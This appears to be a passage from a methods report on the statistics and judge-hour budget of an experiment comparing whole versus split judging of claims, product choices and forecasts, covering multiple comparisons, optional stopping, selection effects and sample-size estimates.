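An experimenter who compares many versions of a scheme has to set a stricter standard for each comparison, or some will look significant by luck. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that the simplest correction multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11. The experimenter can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison beforehand.

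Forecasting questions resolve one by one, so the experimenter may want to check the scores every week and stop once the difference is significant. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. Some tests remain valid however often the experimenter checks, but in Kotawala's data they needed about 2.15 times as many questions. Fixing the stopping date in advance requires fewer questions, but the experimenter then has to continue even if the result looks obvious halfway through.

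Picking the best of many versions on a few questions can also reward risk-taking instead of accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments with ten yes-or-no questions each. Those who most often reached the top five were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Unskilled forecasters came next, and skilled forecasters who gave honest probabilities came last. If an experimenter tries 20 sets of instructions on ten questions and keeps the winner, it may just be the set that produced extreme answers that happened to be right.

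With a fixed plan, the experimenter may learn something useful during the experiment and be unable to use it in the main test. The experimenter should therefore use small trials beforehand to settle the instructions, the scoring and the grouping of questions, and exclude all trial questions from the final result.

### A budget in judge-hours

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether splitting an item into five parts improves on judging it whole, for claims, product choices or forecasts. The budget below assumes that:

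- both arms receive the same items, and no judge sees an item twice
- for claims and products, splitting raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and exactly one arm is right on 30% of items
- for forecasts, the true gap in Brier score is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1
- the key is wrong on 10% of claims, but there are no errors for products (a program calculates the answer from fixed weights) or forecasts (a person checks each resolution)
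- items come in groups of three claims per topic, ten choices per invented buyer and three forecasts per event, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group
- judging a whole item takes 11 minutes, as in the COVID-19 debates, and judging five parts takes 4 minutes each

Each item therefore takes 31 minutes of judging across the two arms.

| | Claims | Product choices | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
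| Independent items with a perfect key | 233 | 233 | 784 |
| After allowing for key errors | 365 | 233 | 784 |
| After allowing for groups | 438 | 443 | 941 |
| Judge-hours | 226 | 229 | 486 |

Resolving the forecasts by hand would take another 204 hours at Bosse and colleagues' average of 13 minutes per question. The table also leaves out the time for writing questions, training judges and replacing people who drop out. The correlation of 0.1 and the four minutes per part are guesses.

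The budget depends most on the size of the gap. If splitting improves accuracy on claims by only five percentage points, the experiment needs about 1,760 claims and 910 judge-hours. The disagreement share matters less, but the experimenter can estimate it to within about 13 percentage points with a trial of 50 claims, which would take 26 judge-hours. If the share turned out to be 43% instead of 30%, the experiment would need about 630 claims and 325 judge-hours.
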